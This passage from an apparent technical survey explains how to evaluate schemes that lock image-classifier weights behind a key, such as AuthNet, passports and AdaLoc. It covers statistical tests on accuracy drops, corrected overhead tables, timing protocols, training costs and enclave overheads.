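- Random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and the order of the data. The fresh-training figure of 57.2% came with a spread of 1.5 points between runs, so a difference of a point or two from a single run means little without the statistical tests that apply equally to legitimate accuracy.
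- What the user, the inspector and the attacker each know.

It is better to give attacks on different locks the same tuning budget than the same settings, because settings that suit one attack may ruin another. The coreset benchmark uses identical settings for every method so that tuning cannot favour any of them, which works when every method ends with training the same kind of fresh network. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) instead lets its attacker try four learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, and gives the unlocked network the same four. The locked network did best at one rate, while a different rate let the unlocked network reach the same level with the least training text, 4.8 times less than the locked network used. A test at a single rate would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

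What the attacker knows can change a result more than any other test condition. Xu and colleagues tested an attack that trains a program to imitate their hidden key. An attacker with 5,000 plain CIFAR-10 images reached 10.00% accuracy, no better than guessing. With the same number of images in both plain and keyed form, the attacker reached 56.84%. The legitimate user also holds the program that embeds keys in images, so an attacker who steals that program but not the key is a separate case.

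Papers differ on how much of the design they treat as secret. Cai and colleagues assume that the owner does not disclose the location of AuthNet's gate layer. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can find where AdaLoc's missing weights belong, because those positions hold zeros, and Chen and colleagues also treat passport layers as easy to locate. A comparison that kept these assumptions would give AuthNet an advantage unrelated to the strength of its lock. A fairer comparison would let both the attacker and the inspector know the published design of every scheme, give them the same access to the weights, and withhold only the key and the owner's random choices.

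## Measuring the accuracy kept for authorised users

Published accuracy drops for image models are mostly below three percentage points, and papers usually give them without a margin of error. A difference that small can come from the choice of test images or from random variation in training. An evaluator has to find out how much accuracy varies without the authentication scheme before attributing a drop to it.

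### Comparing two models on the same images

The basic method is to train and test the models in pairs:

1. Train several baseline models, say five, that differ only in their random seeds.
2. Protect a copy of each one, with a new key each time. Give the original as many extra passes through the ordinary training data as the copy received during protection.
3. Run both models of each pair on the same test images, with the key for the protected model and without it for the baseline. Record which images each model gets right. These images should play no part in choosing the lock's settings or in deciding when to stop training.
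4. Subtract the protected model's accuracy from the baseline's within each pair, and report the average difference with an interval.

Suppose a protected model gets 78 fewer of 10,000 images right than its baseline, a drop of 0.78 points. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not help to decide which is better. The evidence is in the images that only one of them gets right. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses just these:

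z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

Here b is the number of images that only the baseline gets right, and c is the number that only the protected model gets right. If the two models were equally accurate, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. With n test images, an approximate 95% interval for the drop in accuracy is (b − c ± 1.96 × √(b + c)) ÷ n.

Cai and colleagues found a drop of 0.78 points for ResNet18 when they compared AuthNet with passports. Their tables give only accuracies, so the disagreement counts here are assumed. If the models disagree on 1,000 images, b is 539 and c is 461. Then z is about 2.5, and the interval runs from 0.16 to 1.40 points. If they disagree on 1,600 images, z is about 1.95, and the interval just includes zero. The higher count is close to the 1,635 disagreements expected if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. AuthNet leaves the head of the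 network unchanged, so the two models probably share many mistakes and disagree on fewer images.

McNemar's test accounts only for chance in the choice of test images, so several seeds are needed to account for chance in training. Suppose five pairs gave accuracy drops of 0.5, 1.1, 0.3, 1.2 and 0.8 points. The average is again 0.78, and the standard deviation is 0.38. For five values, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.78 × 0.38 ÷ √5, which gives 0.30 to 1.26 points.

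A lock may still reduce accuracy even if the interval for the loss includes zero. An owner who wants to call the loss negligible should decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, then check that the whole interval lies below that limit. With a limit of one point, none of the intervals above would support the claim.

### Rechecking AuthNet's accuracy table

Published accuracies set a lower limit on z even without disagreement counts. Two models cannot disagree on more images than their combined number of mistakes, so using that total as the count gives the smallest possible z. The table applies this to AuthNet's six networks, each with a test set of 10,000 images.

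| Network | Baseline accuracy | Legitimate accuracy | Drop (points) | Smallest possible size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.66% | 98.38% | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| AlexNet | 88.02% | 85.58% | 2.44 | 4.7 |
| VGG13 | 87.87% | 86.95% | 0.92 | 1.8 |
| MobileNet-v3 | 86.69% | 88.11% | −1.42 (a gain) | 2.8 |
| ResNet18 | 92.00% | 90.63% | 1.37 | 3.3 |
| ResNet50 | 76.74% | 74.54% | 2.20 | 3.2 |

For four of the networks, the difference is too large for the choice of test images to explain, no matter how the mistakes overlap. For LeNet and VGG13, the choice of test images may or may not explain it. Random variation in training could still explain some of the differences, including the gain.

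The six changes in accuracy average a drop of 0.97 points, not the 1.18 that Cai and colleagues state. Leaving out MobileNet-v3, which gained accuracy, gives 1.44, and counting its gain as no change gives 1.20, so neither explains their figure. Their erroneous average slightly overstates how much accuracy AuthNet loses.

The discrepancy between the baselines matters more. The running text gives the unprotected ResNet50's accuracy as 62.52%, but the table gives 76.74%. If the text were right, the lock would have raised accuracy by 12 points, so the table is more believable. The 62.52% may be the accuracy on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, while the protected network sorts images into only the 20 coarse ones.

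ResNet18 has a baseline of 92.00% in the main table and 91.41% in the comparison with passports. Its legitimate accuracy is 90.63% in both, so the drop is either 1.37 or 0.78 points, and the smallest possible z is either 3.3 or 1.8. The 2024 version of the paper also gives two legitimate accuracies for AlexNet, 85.58% in the main results and 85.12% in the experiment with intercepted images. These discrepancies of about half a point are as large as many of the differences between competing schemes.

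The drop in accuracy also depends on the lock's settings. The 0.92-point drop for VGG13 came from a lock with 10 authentication bits, placed after the ninth layer. In the 2024 version, Cai and colleagues varied one setting at a time on the same baseline. The drop was 3.25 points with 80 authentication bits, 6.82 when the key had to produce a signal at 50 times the normal activity instead of twice, and 9.12 with the gate layer moved to the twelfth layer. Spreading the bits over three layers reduced accuracy for authorised users to 83.16%, a drop of 4.71 points.

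### Locked networks that beat their baselines

MobileNet-v3's accuracy rose by 1.42 points with AuthNet, and in the same paper AlexNet's rose by 1.20 points with passports. There is no obvious reason why an authentication scheme would improve photograph recognition, so something else probably changed as well.

Extra training is the simplest explanation. Cai and colleagues trained the VGG13 baseline for 50 passes through the data, then fine-tuned the protected copy's tail for another 50 at a learning rate that started ten times higher. MobileNet-v3 also got 50 passes of fine-tuning. A fair baseline would get the same extra passes on the same layers, using plain images with their correct labels. But extra training cannot be the whole explanation, because AlexNet got 200 extra passes, the most of any network, and had the largest drop.

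Running the baseline on keyed images also helps, because it separates the accuracy lost to the key from the effect of retraining. Xu and colleagues did this for IDEA. The key lowered the accuracy of an unprotected ResNet-18 from 93.58% to 91.87% on CIFAR-10, and from 97.29% to 92.26% on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs. The protected networks scored 93.15% and 97.78% with the key. Retraining recovered most of the loss on CIFAR-10 and more than all of it on GTSRB.

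The gain from passports may have other causes. Fan and colleagues note that their training keeps every channel's scale away from zero, so no channel becomes inactive, and that this slightly improves performance. The gain may also come from using the wrong baseline. Cai and colleagues list a separate unprotected ResNet18 for each scheme in their timing results, with different training times, but use one baseline for both schemes in their accuracy comparison. If the passport code came with its own version of each network, the proper baseline would be that version without passports.

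Fan and colleagues handled a similar problem well. Their V2 passports, which prove ownership without locking the network, do not work with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling a layer's outputs. They used group normalisation instead and trained a second baseline with it. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 with V2 passports scored 72.15%, against 72.06% for the baseline with group normalisation and 76.25% for the one with batch normalisation. The passports themselves did not reduce accuracy, but a customer who would otherwise have received the network with batch normalisation loses 4.10 points. An evaluator should report both differences when a scheme forces a change of design.

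### The passport method in four papers

Several groups have measured the accuracy of passport networks on CIFAR-10, with quite different results:

| Who ran the test | Network | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with passport | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | AlexNet | 91.12% | 90.91% | 0.21 |
| Fan and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 94.85% | 94.62% | 0.23 |
| Cai and colleagues | AlexNet | 88.02% | 89.22% | −1.20 (a gain) |
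| Cai and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 91.41% | 89.67% | 1.74 |
| Xu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 93.58% | 93.07% | 0.51 |

A fourth group, Ren, Li and colleagues, in *ActiveDaemon*, give a drop of 0.39 points from a baseline of 93.26%.

In their own comparison, Cai and colleagues report an average accuracy drop of 0.27 points for passports and 1.61 for AuthNet. The passport average is close to the original result only because a gain on one network nearly cancels a loss on the other. Accuracy with passports was 3.64 points higher than with AuthNet on AlexNet, but 0.96 points lower on ResNet18. Because the comparison covers only two networks and they give opposite results, it does not establish which scheme keeps more accuracy.

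Cai and colleagues also start from weaker networks. Fan and colleagues trained for 200 passes and lowered the learning rate twice. Their baselines were more than three points higher than those of Cai and colleagues, and their ResNet-18 with passports was almost five points higher. An undertrained baseline still has room to improve, so any extra or better training that comes with the lock can hide the accuracy the lock takes away. On the stronger baselines, the passport method loses about 0.2 to 0.5 points. AuthNet has not been tested in a comparable way on a network that starts at 94% or 95%.

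### Other schemes and larger datasets

Xu and colleagues tested IDEA on four networks and four datasets. Accuracy with the key fell in eight of the sixteen cases and rose in the other eight. The changes ranged from −1.50 to +1.77 points and averaged +0.12. All four networks lost between 0.26 and 0.82 points on CIFAR-10. The larger changes were on datasets with few test images. On Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects with 1,735 test images, a gain of 1.50 points is only 26 images, and its z-score could be as low as 0.9.

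The paper lists 1,000 test images for ImageNet-10, but its main table includes accuracies such as 88.85%, and accuracies on 1,000 images would be multiples of 0.1%. All the ImageNet-10 figures fit a test set of 2,600 images. If that is the size, the gain of 1.77 points is 46 images and the loss of 1.50 points is 39. The z values could be as low as 1.8 and 1.6, so chance could explain either change.

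Some accuracy losses are large enough to be clear without a statistical test. Xu and colleagues also rebuilt the pixel-shuffling scheme. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 lost 1.17 percentage points of accuracy with the smallest shuffling blocks and 11.22 with blocks four times as wide. On Caltech-101, it lost 22.59 points with the wider blocks.

ActiveDaemon hides an authorised user's identity in each image as faint noise. Ren and colleagues report that ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 1.05 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 2.63 on traffic signs. On 20,000 test images from 400 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 1.34 points, from 76.73% to 75.39%. They summarise the loss as less than 1.4%, which leaves out the traffic signs, where the error rate almost tripled from 1.33% to 3.96%.

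The same paper compares ActiveDaemon with passports on ImageNet, where passports reduced accuracy by 2.81 points. But the baseline accuracy for passports was 69.51%, more than seven points below ActiveDaemon's, so the two drops are not directly comparable.

The settings behind ActiveDaemon's main results are also unclear. Ren and colleagues variously give the share of training images that carry the key as 20%, 23% and 50%. This share has a large effect on accuracy. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, a share of 20% gave a legitimate accuracy of 88.9%, 4.5 points below the baseline, and the best result at any share was 92.8%. On ImageNet, that experiment gave more than 78.9% with a share of 23%, which would be a gain of over two points instead of the reported drop.

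How the owner labels plain images during training can also affect legitimate accuracy. When Ren and colleagues gave each plain image the label of the next class, legitimate accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.24 points, whereas random labels lowered it by 1.22 points. Xu and colleagues found a drop of only 0.05 points for SSAT, which also shifts labels by one. A fixed shift is probably easier for a network to learn than random labels, but an attacker can reverse it.

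Some schemes are designed to cause no accuracy drop for authorised users. *ActiveGuard* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2021) puts the lock in a control layer at the end of the network and removes this layer once a user has proved their identity. Accuracy went from 99.12% to 99.15% on handwritten digits and from 91.38% to 91.46% on CIFAR-10. These changes come from retraining the network to add a watermark, not from the lock. Across different watermark lengths and locations, accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 91.25% to 91.57%, which gives some idea of how much retraining alone can shift a result.

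Xue and colleagues describe ActiveGuard's accuracy of 99.15% as higher than the 90.89% they quote for passports. ActiveGuard's figure is for handwritten digits, while the passport figure is for CIFAR-10, a much harder task. On CIFAR-10, ActiveGuard reaches 91.46% and passports 90.89%, but these results come from different networks with different baselines.

### What an average hides

The losses may fall on a few classes. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes, so an overall drop of 0.78 points would lower accuracy by 7.8 points on one class if it fell on that class alone. ActiveDaemon's drop on traffic signs amounts to about 332 of 12,630 test images, and the average sign has only 294. A network could therefore stop recognising one kind of sign and still have the same overall accuracy.

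An evaluator can run McNemar's test on each class separately, but has to allow for the number of tests. With ten independent tests and no real differences, there is a 40% chance that at least one z falls outside ±1.96. Raising the limit to about ±2.8 lowers this chance to 5%. Small classes remain a problem. In the 400-class ImageNet test, each class has 50 test images, so one image changes that class's accuracy by two percentage points.

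Confidence can change while accuracy stays the same. Most classifiers attach a score to each answer, and users may rely on it, for example by sending doubtful cases to a person. The scores are well calibrated if answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. To check this, an evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

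calibration error = Σ (group's share of answers × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|)

Suppose a baseline and a protected model are both right 90% of the time, but the baseline gives every answer 90% confidence and the protected model gives every answer 99%. The accuracy drop is zero, but the calibration error has risen from 0 to 9 percentage points. AuthNet's fine-tuning on random labels might affect confidence scores, so an evaluator should check them.

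Users' images may also be darker, blurrier or more compressed than those in the test set, and the change may happen before or after the user applies the key. An evaluator should test both cases, because a change after the key is applied can damage the key as well as the picture. The provably safe range of changes is narrower for AuthNet than for an ordinary network, which is some reason for concern. However, when Cai and colleagues added noise to keyed images, legitimate accuracy rose slightly, from 86.95% to 87.36% on VGG13 and from 85.12% to 86.46% on AlexNet. They attribute this to their noise function, which sharpens the texture of the images, so other kinds of damage need separate tests.

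Customers who fine-tune a network for a new task may lose accuracy that the original test did not measure. Fan and colleagues took a ResNet-18 with V1 passports that had lost only 0.23 points on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for two other datasets. It finished 2.99 points below the baseline on CIFAR-100 and 6.85 points below on Caltech-101. But a passport network trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned for CIFAR-10 finished 2.06 points above its baseline, so the effect is not consistent.

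Finally, accuracy can depend on which key a user receives. In ActiveGuard, each user proves their identity with an altered image. Xue and colleagues made 100 such images for each of 30 users and found that 96% to 100% of each user's images worked on the network for handwritten digits. A user who received a faulty image would get random answers. Expected accuracy across all the images made for the user with the lowest rate is about 95.5%, instead of 99.15%. The owner can avoid this loss by testing each image before sending it.

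With ActiveDaemon, all users share one network. Ren and colleagues tested 18 identities on ImageNet and found accuracy drops from 0.97 to 1.92 points, with an average of 1.52. Their main result, a drop of 1.34 points, matches the first identity in the list, and 13 of the other 17 had larger drops. The drop also depends on the program that turns an identity into noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it was 1.94 points when that program had been trained on the same dataset and 3.27 when trained on ImageNet.

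## Measuring the extra computation

Papers usually report a lock's extra computation as one or two percentages. Cai and colleagues report that AuthNet adds 1.32% to ResNet18's inference time and passports add 17.65%, but the raw times behind these figures do not support so large a gap.

### Costs paid once, per load and per query

An evaluator can add the costs of training, loading and querying together:

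total extra cost = T + L × l + Q × q

T is the extra computation for making the lock, l for each time a user loads the model, and q for each query. L and Q are the numbers of loads and queries. Any report should also list the three terms separately, because different people bear them. Fan and colleagues argue that extra training time is acceptable because the owner bears it, while users run inference constantly and need it to be fast.

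If every customer gets a separate copy with its own key, the owner must repeat the computation T for each customer. The owner may also have to repeat it for each update. Cai and colleagues advise owners to adapt the network to its new task before embedding the lock, so an AuthNet owner repeats the locking after every such change. An AdaLoc owner avoids this by keeping all updates inside the key.

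AdaLoc adds most of its extra computation at loading, when the user's program unlocks the network by writing the missing weights back. Wang and colleagues don't report how long this takes, but its relative effect depends on how many queries follow each load. Suppose, hypothetically, that unlocking takes 50 milliseconds and a query takes 5. An app that loads the network to classify a single photograph would spend ten times as long on unlocking as on the query. A server that answers a million queries after each load would spend 0.001% as long on unlocking as on its queries.

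### Operations, time, memory and energy

An operation count is the number of multiplications and additions that a network performs for one input. It follows from the layer sizes, so it is the same on every machine and has no random variation. For a convolutional layer:

multiply-adds = output positions × output channels × input channels × kernel area

A multiply-add is one multiplication and the addition that follows it. A late layer of ResNet-18 has 4 × 4 output positions, 512 output channels, 512 input channels and a 3 × 3 kernel, so it needs 37.7 million multiply-adds per image. The whole network needs about 550 million per image in the version that Fan and colleagues use for CIFAR-10.

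An AuthNet user performs one multiplication and one addition for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, which is about 0.0006% of the network's computation.

For passports, the answer depends on the batch size, the number of images that the network processes together. Fan and colleagues put the passports in the last group of convolutional layers in ResNet-18, which accounts for about 24% of the network's operations. At each forward pass, V1 convolves the kernels in these layers with two passport arrays as well as with the user's images. Each array is the size of one image's data at that point in the network, however many images are in the batch. The extra work is therefore the same for one image as for 256:

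| Images in the batch | Extra operations with V1 passports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 8 | 5.9% |
| 64 | 0.7% |
| 256 | 0.2% |

Convolution and averaging are both linear, so a better program could average the passport values first and then multiply each weight once, instead of once for each of the 16 output positions. This would reduce the extra operations for a single image from 48% to about 3%. The 48% figure therefore applies to the published procedure, not to passports in general.

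Latency is the time between sending a query and receiving the answer. The operation count can be a poor predictor of latency, because a graphics processor (GPU) performs thousands of operations at once but needs a fixed time to start each new step. Suppose each step takes 5 microseconds to start. Passports in four layers add two convolutions and two averages per layer, or 16 steps. Starting them takes 80 microseconds, which is 4% of a query that lasts 2 milliseconds, even if the arithmetic takes no time. Moving data between the processor and its memory also takes time that the operation count leaves out.

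Latency also differs from throughput, the number of queries answered per second. Larger batches usually raise throughput, but each user may wait longer. A lock that adds little overhead in a data centre with large batches may add much more on a phone that handles one photograph at a time.

Memory includes both the size of the stored files and the peak amount in use while the network runs. The keys differ widely in size. With four bytes per number, an AuthNet key for CIFAR-10 images takes 16 kilobytes, and the passports for ResNet-18 take about 0.3 megabytes. An AdaLoc key for the same network takes about 2 megabytes, plus the list of positions.

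Energy is average power multiplied by time. A program that draws 250 watts for 2.0 seconds uses 500 joules, while one that draws 200 watts for 2.1 seconds uses 420, so a slower program can use less energy. On a battery-powered device, energy may matter more than a few milliseconds of delay. Cai et al. and Fan et al. compare only times.

### A timing protocol

The overheads in question are often a few percent, and a careless timing can easily be wrong by more than that. The following steps deal with the common causes of error:

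1. Run both models in the same software on the same machine, with the same number format and the same code for loading images. The baseline should be the network from which the owner made the protected model.
2. Decide what the timer covers. It should start when the program has a plain image and stop when the program has the answer, so that it includes applying the key. Time the loading of the model separately.
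3. Warm up. Run a few dozen batches through each model before timing anything, because the first runs include one-off work such as reserving memory and choosing the fastest routine for each layer.
4. Wait for the GPU to finish. A program typically hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting, so a timer in the program may stop while the GPU is still computing. The program has to request a signal that all the work is complete before it reads the clock, both at the start and at the end.
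5. Use several batch sizes, including 1.
6. Alternate the order. A processor slows down as it heats up, so timing all the baseline runs first would favour the baseline. An order such as baseline, protected, protected, baseline cancels a steady drift.
7. Repeat the whole sequence, restarting the program several times, and report the median difference with its spread.
8. Time the baseline against itself. Load two copies of the baseline model, treat one as if it were protected, and follow the same steps. Any difference is noise.

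The last step shows how small an overhead the experiment can detect. If two identical models differ by up to 2% in either direction, an overhead of 1.3% measured in a comparable run is not evidence that the lock adds any computation. More repetitions may narrow the range.

Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) follow several of these principles in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, a study of protected memory on Arm processors. They run the same network and code with and without protection. For each condition they start five virtual machines and run five inferences on each, for a total of 25 repetitions. They report loading, reading the input, computing and writing the answer separately, which shows where the extra work arises.

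### Reworking AuthNet's inference times

Cai and colleagues timed 10,000 queries per network on a server with two RTX 3090 graphics cards, and repeated this ten times. They do not give the batch size for these runs or the spread between repetitions. The table shows their average times for ResNet18 (presumably in seconds, though they give no unit) and three ways to calculate the overhead.

| | Passports | AuthNet |
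|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 1.87 | 3.16 |
| Setting up the passport | 0.33 | none |
| Running the protected model | 1.80 | 3.20 |
| Published overhead | 17.65% | 1.32% |
| Overhead from total time | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Set-up alone, if done once per 100 runs | 0.18% | not applicable |

The published figure for passports is 0.33 ÷ 1.87, which is the set-up time alone divided by the baseline. For AuthNet, Cai and colleagues use the difference between the total times, which is also how they define computation cost. The same formula for passports gives (0.33 + 1.80 − 1.87) ÷ 1.87, or 13.9%.

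Even the 13.9% figure applies only if the program repeats the set-up for each run of 10,000 queries. Because the scale and shift values are the same for every image, a program can compute them once and reuse them. Over 100 runs, or a million queries, the set-up would then amount to 0.33 against a baseline total of 187, or 0.18%. This is less than AuthNet's 1.32%, because an AuthNet user has to prepare every new image.

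Storing the values saves computation but weakens security. For ResNet-18 they are only 4,096 numbers, and together with the kernels they make an ordinary, unlocked network, so anyone who copies the device's memory gets a working model. Recomputing the values shortens their exposure, but this helps only if the passport is also out of reach between queries. An attacker who finds the passport in the same memory can use it to compute the values.

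The times also give a rough idea of the noise. After set-up, the passport network ran in 1.80, 0.07 less than its baseline. A lock should not make a network do less work, so the difference must come from random variation or differences in the code. AuthNet's entire measured effect is smaller, at 0.04, so its true overhead might be close to zero or several percent. We can't tell which from the published averages.

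A larger problem is that the two baseline models take 1.87 and 3.16, although both are unprotected ResNet18 networks for the same images. The 1.29 gap is about 32 times the time that AuthNet adds. Something else, perhaps the way each program loads its images, affects the times much more than the locks do. The gap also distorts the percentages, since AuthNet's extra 0.04 would be 2.1% of the faster baseline and the passports' extra 0.26 would be 8.2% of the slower one. Although passports add more time, the network with passports finished sooner, in 2.13 compared with 3.20 for the AuthNet network.

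AuthNet's measured overhead is also about 2,400 times larger than its share of the operations. Cai and colleagues attribute the extra time mainly to preparing the images. That is plausible, since a separate step has a start-up time and has to read and write every pixel, however little arithmetic it does. If they are right, the preparation should take the same time whichever network follows it, and the percentage should be highest for the fastest networks. The published overheads are:

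| Network | Extra inference time with AuthNet |
|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | 4.50% |
| LeNet | 3.71% |
| VGG13 | 1.44% |
| ResNet18 | 1.32% |
| AlexNet | 0.90% |
| ResNet50 | 0.51% |

Most of the order fits, since MobileNet-v3 and LeNet are small networks and ResNet50 is the deepest. AlexNet does not fit, at least if it runs as it did for Fan and colleagues, whose AlexNet took about half as long as their ResNet-18. Its overhead should then be roughly twice ResNet18's, or about 2.6%, rather than 0.90%. The difference is larger than four of the six overheads, although an error of that size would be unremarkable in most timings.

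### The passport paper's own timings

*Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* contains earlier timings of all three versions of the passport method on a Titan V graphics card. These timings are useful because only V1 needs the passport at inference, while users of V2 and V3 run an ordinary network. The table gives the time in seconds for one pass through the CIFAR-10 data and the change from the baseline.

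| Version | Passport used at inference | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | 0.834 | 1.71 |
| V1 | yes | 0.912 (+9.4%) | 1.94 (+13.5%) |
| V2 | no | 0.830 (−0.5%) | 1.87 (+9.4%) |
| V3 | no | 0.881 (+5.6%) | 1.88 (+9.9%) |

Fan and colleagues summarise V1's overhead as about 10% and state that V2 and V3 add no time. V1's overhead on ResNet-18 is 13.5%, close to the 13.9% from the corrected AuthNet comparison, which makes both figures more believable. But V2, which performs no passport calculation, is also 9.4% slower than the ResNet-18 baseline.

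Group normalisation, which V2 and V3 use in place of batch normalisation, may explain much of that. At inference, batch normalisation rescales each channel with fixed numbers from training, while group normalisation computes new averages for each image. If the baseline in this table uses batch normalisation, the 9.4% comes from a design change that V2 requires, and timing a second baseline with group normalisation would show this. Fan and colleagues trained such a baseline for their accuracy tests but list only one baseline in the timings.

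V2 and V3 differ in their training but not in what users run, so any difference between their running times should be noise. V3 took 6% longer than V2 on AlexNet, while the two were within 1% of each other on ResNet-18. Given a possible error of 6%, V1's 9.4% slowdown on AlexNet is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

The operation count helps show how much of V1's overhead a better program could remove. With 64 images per batch, the size Fan and colleagues used for training, passports add only 0.7% to ResNet-18's operations. If they used a similar batch size for the timings, most of the 13.5% overhead comes from starting extra steps and moving data, and the time these take depends on the program and the hardware.

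### What the owner pays

Cai and colleagues also report the extra training time for ResNet18, as 23.77% for AuthNet and 15.09% for passports. The published comparison understates AuthNet's training time. Training the baseline took 1,690.59. AuthNet's key search took 24.73 and the fine-tuning of the tail took 2,067.78, a total of 2,092.51. The 23.77% is the amount by which this total exceeds the baseline's training time. But AuthNet starts from a trained network, so an owner who doesn't have one must train the baseline first. The full training time is then 3,783.10, which is 124% more than the baseline alone.

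The passport figure of 15.09% is right for an owner who trains a network with passports from the start. It took 2,495.75, compared with 2,168.42 for the baseline. However, an owner who wants passports made from feature maps, as Fan and colleagues prefer, first needs another trained network of the same architecture. An owner who already has a finished network and wants to protect it also pays for the whole of the passport training, because the procedure trains the kernels around the passport. The extra cost, as a share of one baseline training, then becomes:

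| Owner's situation | AuthNet | Passports |
|---|---|---|
| No trained network, random passports | 124% | 15% |
| No trained network, passports from feature maps | 124% | 115% |
| Trained network already available | 124% | 115% |

The two schemes therefore require about the same extra computation when added to an existing network. Passports require much less only if the owner plans for them before training and uses random ones. These percentages are again measured against two different baselines. The passport baseline took 28% longer to train than AuthNet's but 41% less time to run, which suggests that the two programs differed in more than the authentication scheme.

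Fan and colleagues found that V1 passports increased training time by 18% on ResNet-18, 27% on AlexNet and 10% on the larger ResNet-50. For ResNet-18, 200 passes through the training data would take about 122 minutes instead of 104. An extra 18 or 19 minutes on a single graphics card matters little to most owners, but the same percentage would matter more for a network that takes weeks to train.

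Taking the AuthNet paper's times at face value, and assuming random passports and no trained network, AuthNet adds about 1,765 to the owner's training time compared with passports. It cuts users' inference time by 0.22 for every 10,000 queries, so its total training and inference time falls below that of passports after about 80 million queries. If the passport program stores its scale and shift values, AuthNet's total may never fall below that of passports. Even if it does, the owner bears the extra training time and users get the saving, so an owner could not choose a scheme from the total alone.

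### The cost of keeping the key in isolated hardware

None of these figures include the computation needed to protect the key. Cai and colleagues object that schemes that run networks in enclaves can require significant computation. But AuthNet also needs a safe place for its key, such as an enclave, and Cai and colleagues do not count the computation this would add.

Applying an AuthNet key inside an enclave would take little memory and almost no arithmetic, but the keyed image then has to leave the enclave to reach the GPU. Each pixel's key consists of one multiplier and three offsets, so an attacker who sees an image before and after keying has three equations for four unknowns. Two such images are generally enough to solve for the key, unless the user also adds noise. Keeping the key secret from someone who controls the device would require hiding the keyed image as well, which would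 take more computation than applying the key.

*Amulet* (2025) shows how much computation hiding the data can add. An enclave multiplies the network's weights by secret random matrices before an ordinary GPU receives them. For each query, the enclave disguises the input with fresh random numbers, the GPU runs the whole network on disguised data, and the enclave recovers the answer. The fresh random numbers prevent an attacker from learning the secret by comparing inputs before and after they are disguised. During a query, the enclave only prepares the input and handles the output, which is similar to what AuthNet would need.

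The tests ran on a laptop with Intel's SGX enclave and an RTX 2070 graphics card, with one input at a time. *Amulet*'s latency was 2.8 to 4.8 times that of the unprotected network on the same GPU. Running everything inside the enclave took 8 to 9 times as long as *Amulet*, or more than 20 times as long as the unprotected network. Most of *Amulet*'s extra operations come from the simple functions between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Each of these needs four additional matrix multiplications on disguised data. AuthNet would not need them if it left the weights undisguised, so *Amulet*'s figures are too high an estimate for AuthNet with an isolated key. They better reflect the overhead of hiding the entire computation.

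*Amulet* also adds overhead at every stage, which a comparison based on latency alone would miss. For ResNet-18, the first preparation takes 0.069 seconds, and each later query needs another 0.006 seconds to generate new random matrices. If the device generates them while idle, the user does not have to wait, but this still uses energy and limits how many queries the device can answer in a row. The stored model grows by 32% for ResNet-18, from 42.73 to 56.39 megabytes, and almost triples for ResNet-50, from 90.05 to 265.54 megabytes.

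Results vary greatly with the device. *TensorShield* (2025), which uses an enclave for the most critical parts of a network, reports inference up to 25.35 times faster than competing protected methods on a phone-class board with a GPU. On a Raspberry Pi without GPU acceleration, the largest speed-up was 2.53 times. These ratios compare protected systems with one another, so they do not show how much slower *TensorShield* is than an unprotected network.

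Abdollahi and colleagues studied a newer kind of isolation, an Arm extension that runs a whole virtual machine in protected memory. No processor had this extension yet, so they counted instructions in Arm's official simulator. Protection increased the count for one ResNet18 run from 363.2 million to 442.8 million, and for AlexNet from 87.8 million to 105.9 million, an increase of about a fifth in both cases. Reading the input and writing the answer took about twice as many instructions as without protection, but these stages were less than 2% of the total.

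The Arm design's increase of a fifth is not directly comparable with *Amulet*'s factor of 2.8 to 4.8, because the Arm baseline runs on a general-purpose processor and *Amulet*'s runs on a GPU. At the time of the study, secure GPU access was still only planned for the Arm design. A user who gives up the GPU to get this protection could lose much more than a fifth of the speed. Abdollahi and colleagues also warn that their counts do not predict times on real hardware, because the simulator does not reproduce effects such as caching.

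Isolation changes AdaLoc's overhead most of all. Wang and colleagues propose keeping the missing weights in an enclave instead of ordinary memory, following earlier systems that run a small protected part of the network there. But these weights are spread across the layers, so the enclave would have to help compute each layer, and data would pass in and out many times per query. In *Amulet*'s tests, this kind of traffic was a major reason why other split systems were slow. AdaLoc adds no work per query without the enclave, but would add a substantial amount with it, which Wang and colleagues don't measure.

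The key also has to fit in the secure memory available to an application, which Wang and colleagues put at around 10 megabytes. Based on the model sizes in *Amulet*, 5% of ResNet-18 is about 2.1 megabytes, which fits easily, but 5% of ResNet-152 is 11.1 megabytes, which does not. Storing the values at half precision would reduce the larger key to about 5.6 megabytes but might lower accuracy. A smaller key would also fit, but Wang and colleagues found that less than 5% was not always enough for updates to harder tasks.

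## Measuring how visible the mechanism is in the model file

Papers on authentication schemes report accuracy and computation cost in figures that an evaluator can recalculate, but they mostly support claims of imperceptibility with arguments. Cai and colleagues conclude that AuthNet is less perceptible than passports, although none of their metrics measures visibility. To test that conclusion, an evaluator has to define what an inspector is looking for and count how often the inspector finds it.

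### Existence, location and key

An inspector may discover that a lock exists, where it sits or what the key is, and each of these needs its own score. For AuthNet on VGG13, a network of 17 layers, the comparison figures are:

| What the inspector looks for | Task | Score to beat |
|---|---|---|
| A lock | Say which models are protected, given equal numbers of protected and baseline models | 50% right |
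| The gate layer | Name the place where the owner divided the network, out of 16 | 6% right |
| The authentication bits | Name the 10 bits among the gate layer's 256 channels | 0.4 of the 10 right on average |
| The key | Supply a key that makes the network work | 23% accuracy, as with plain images |

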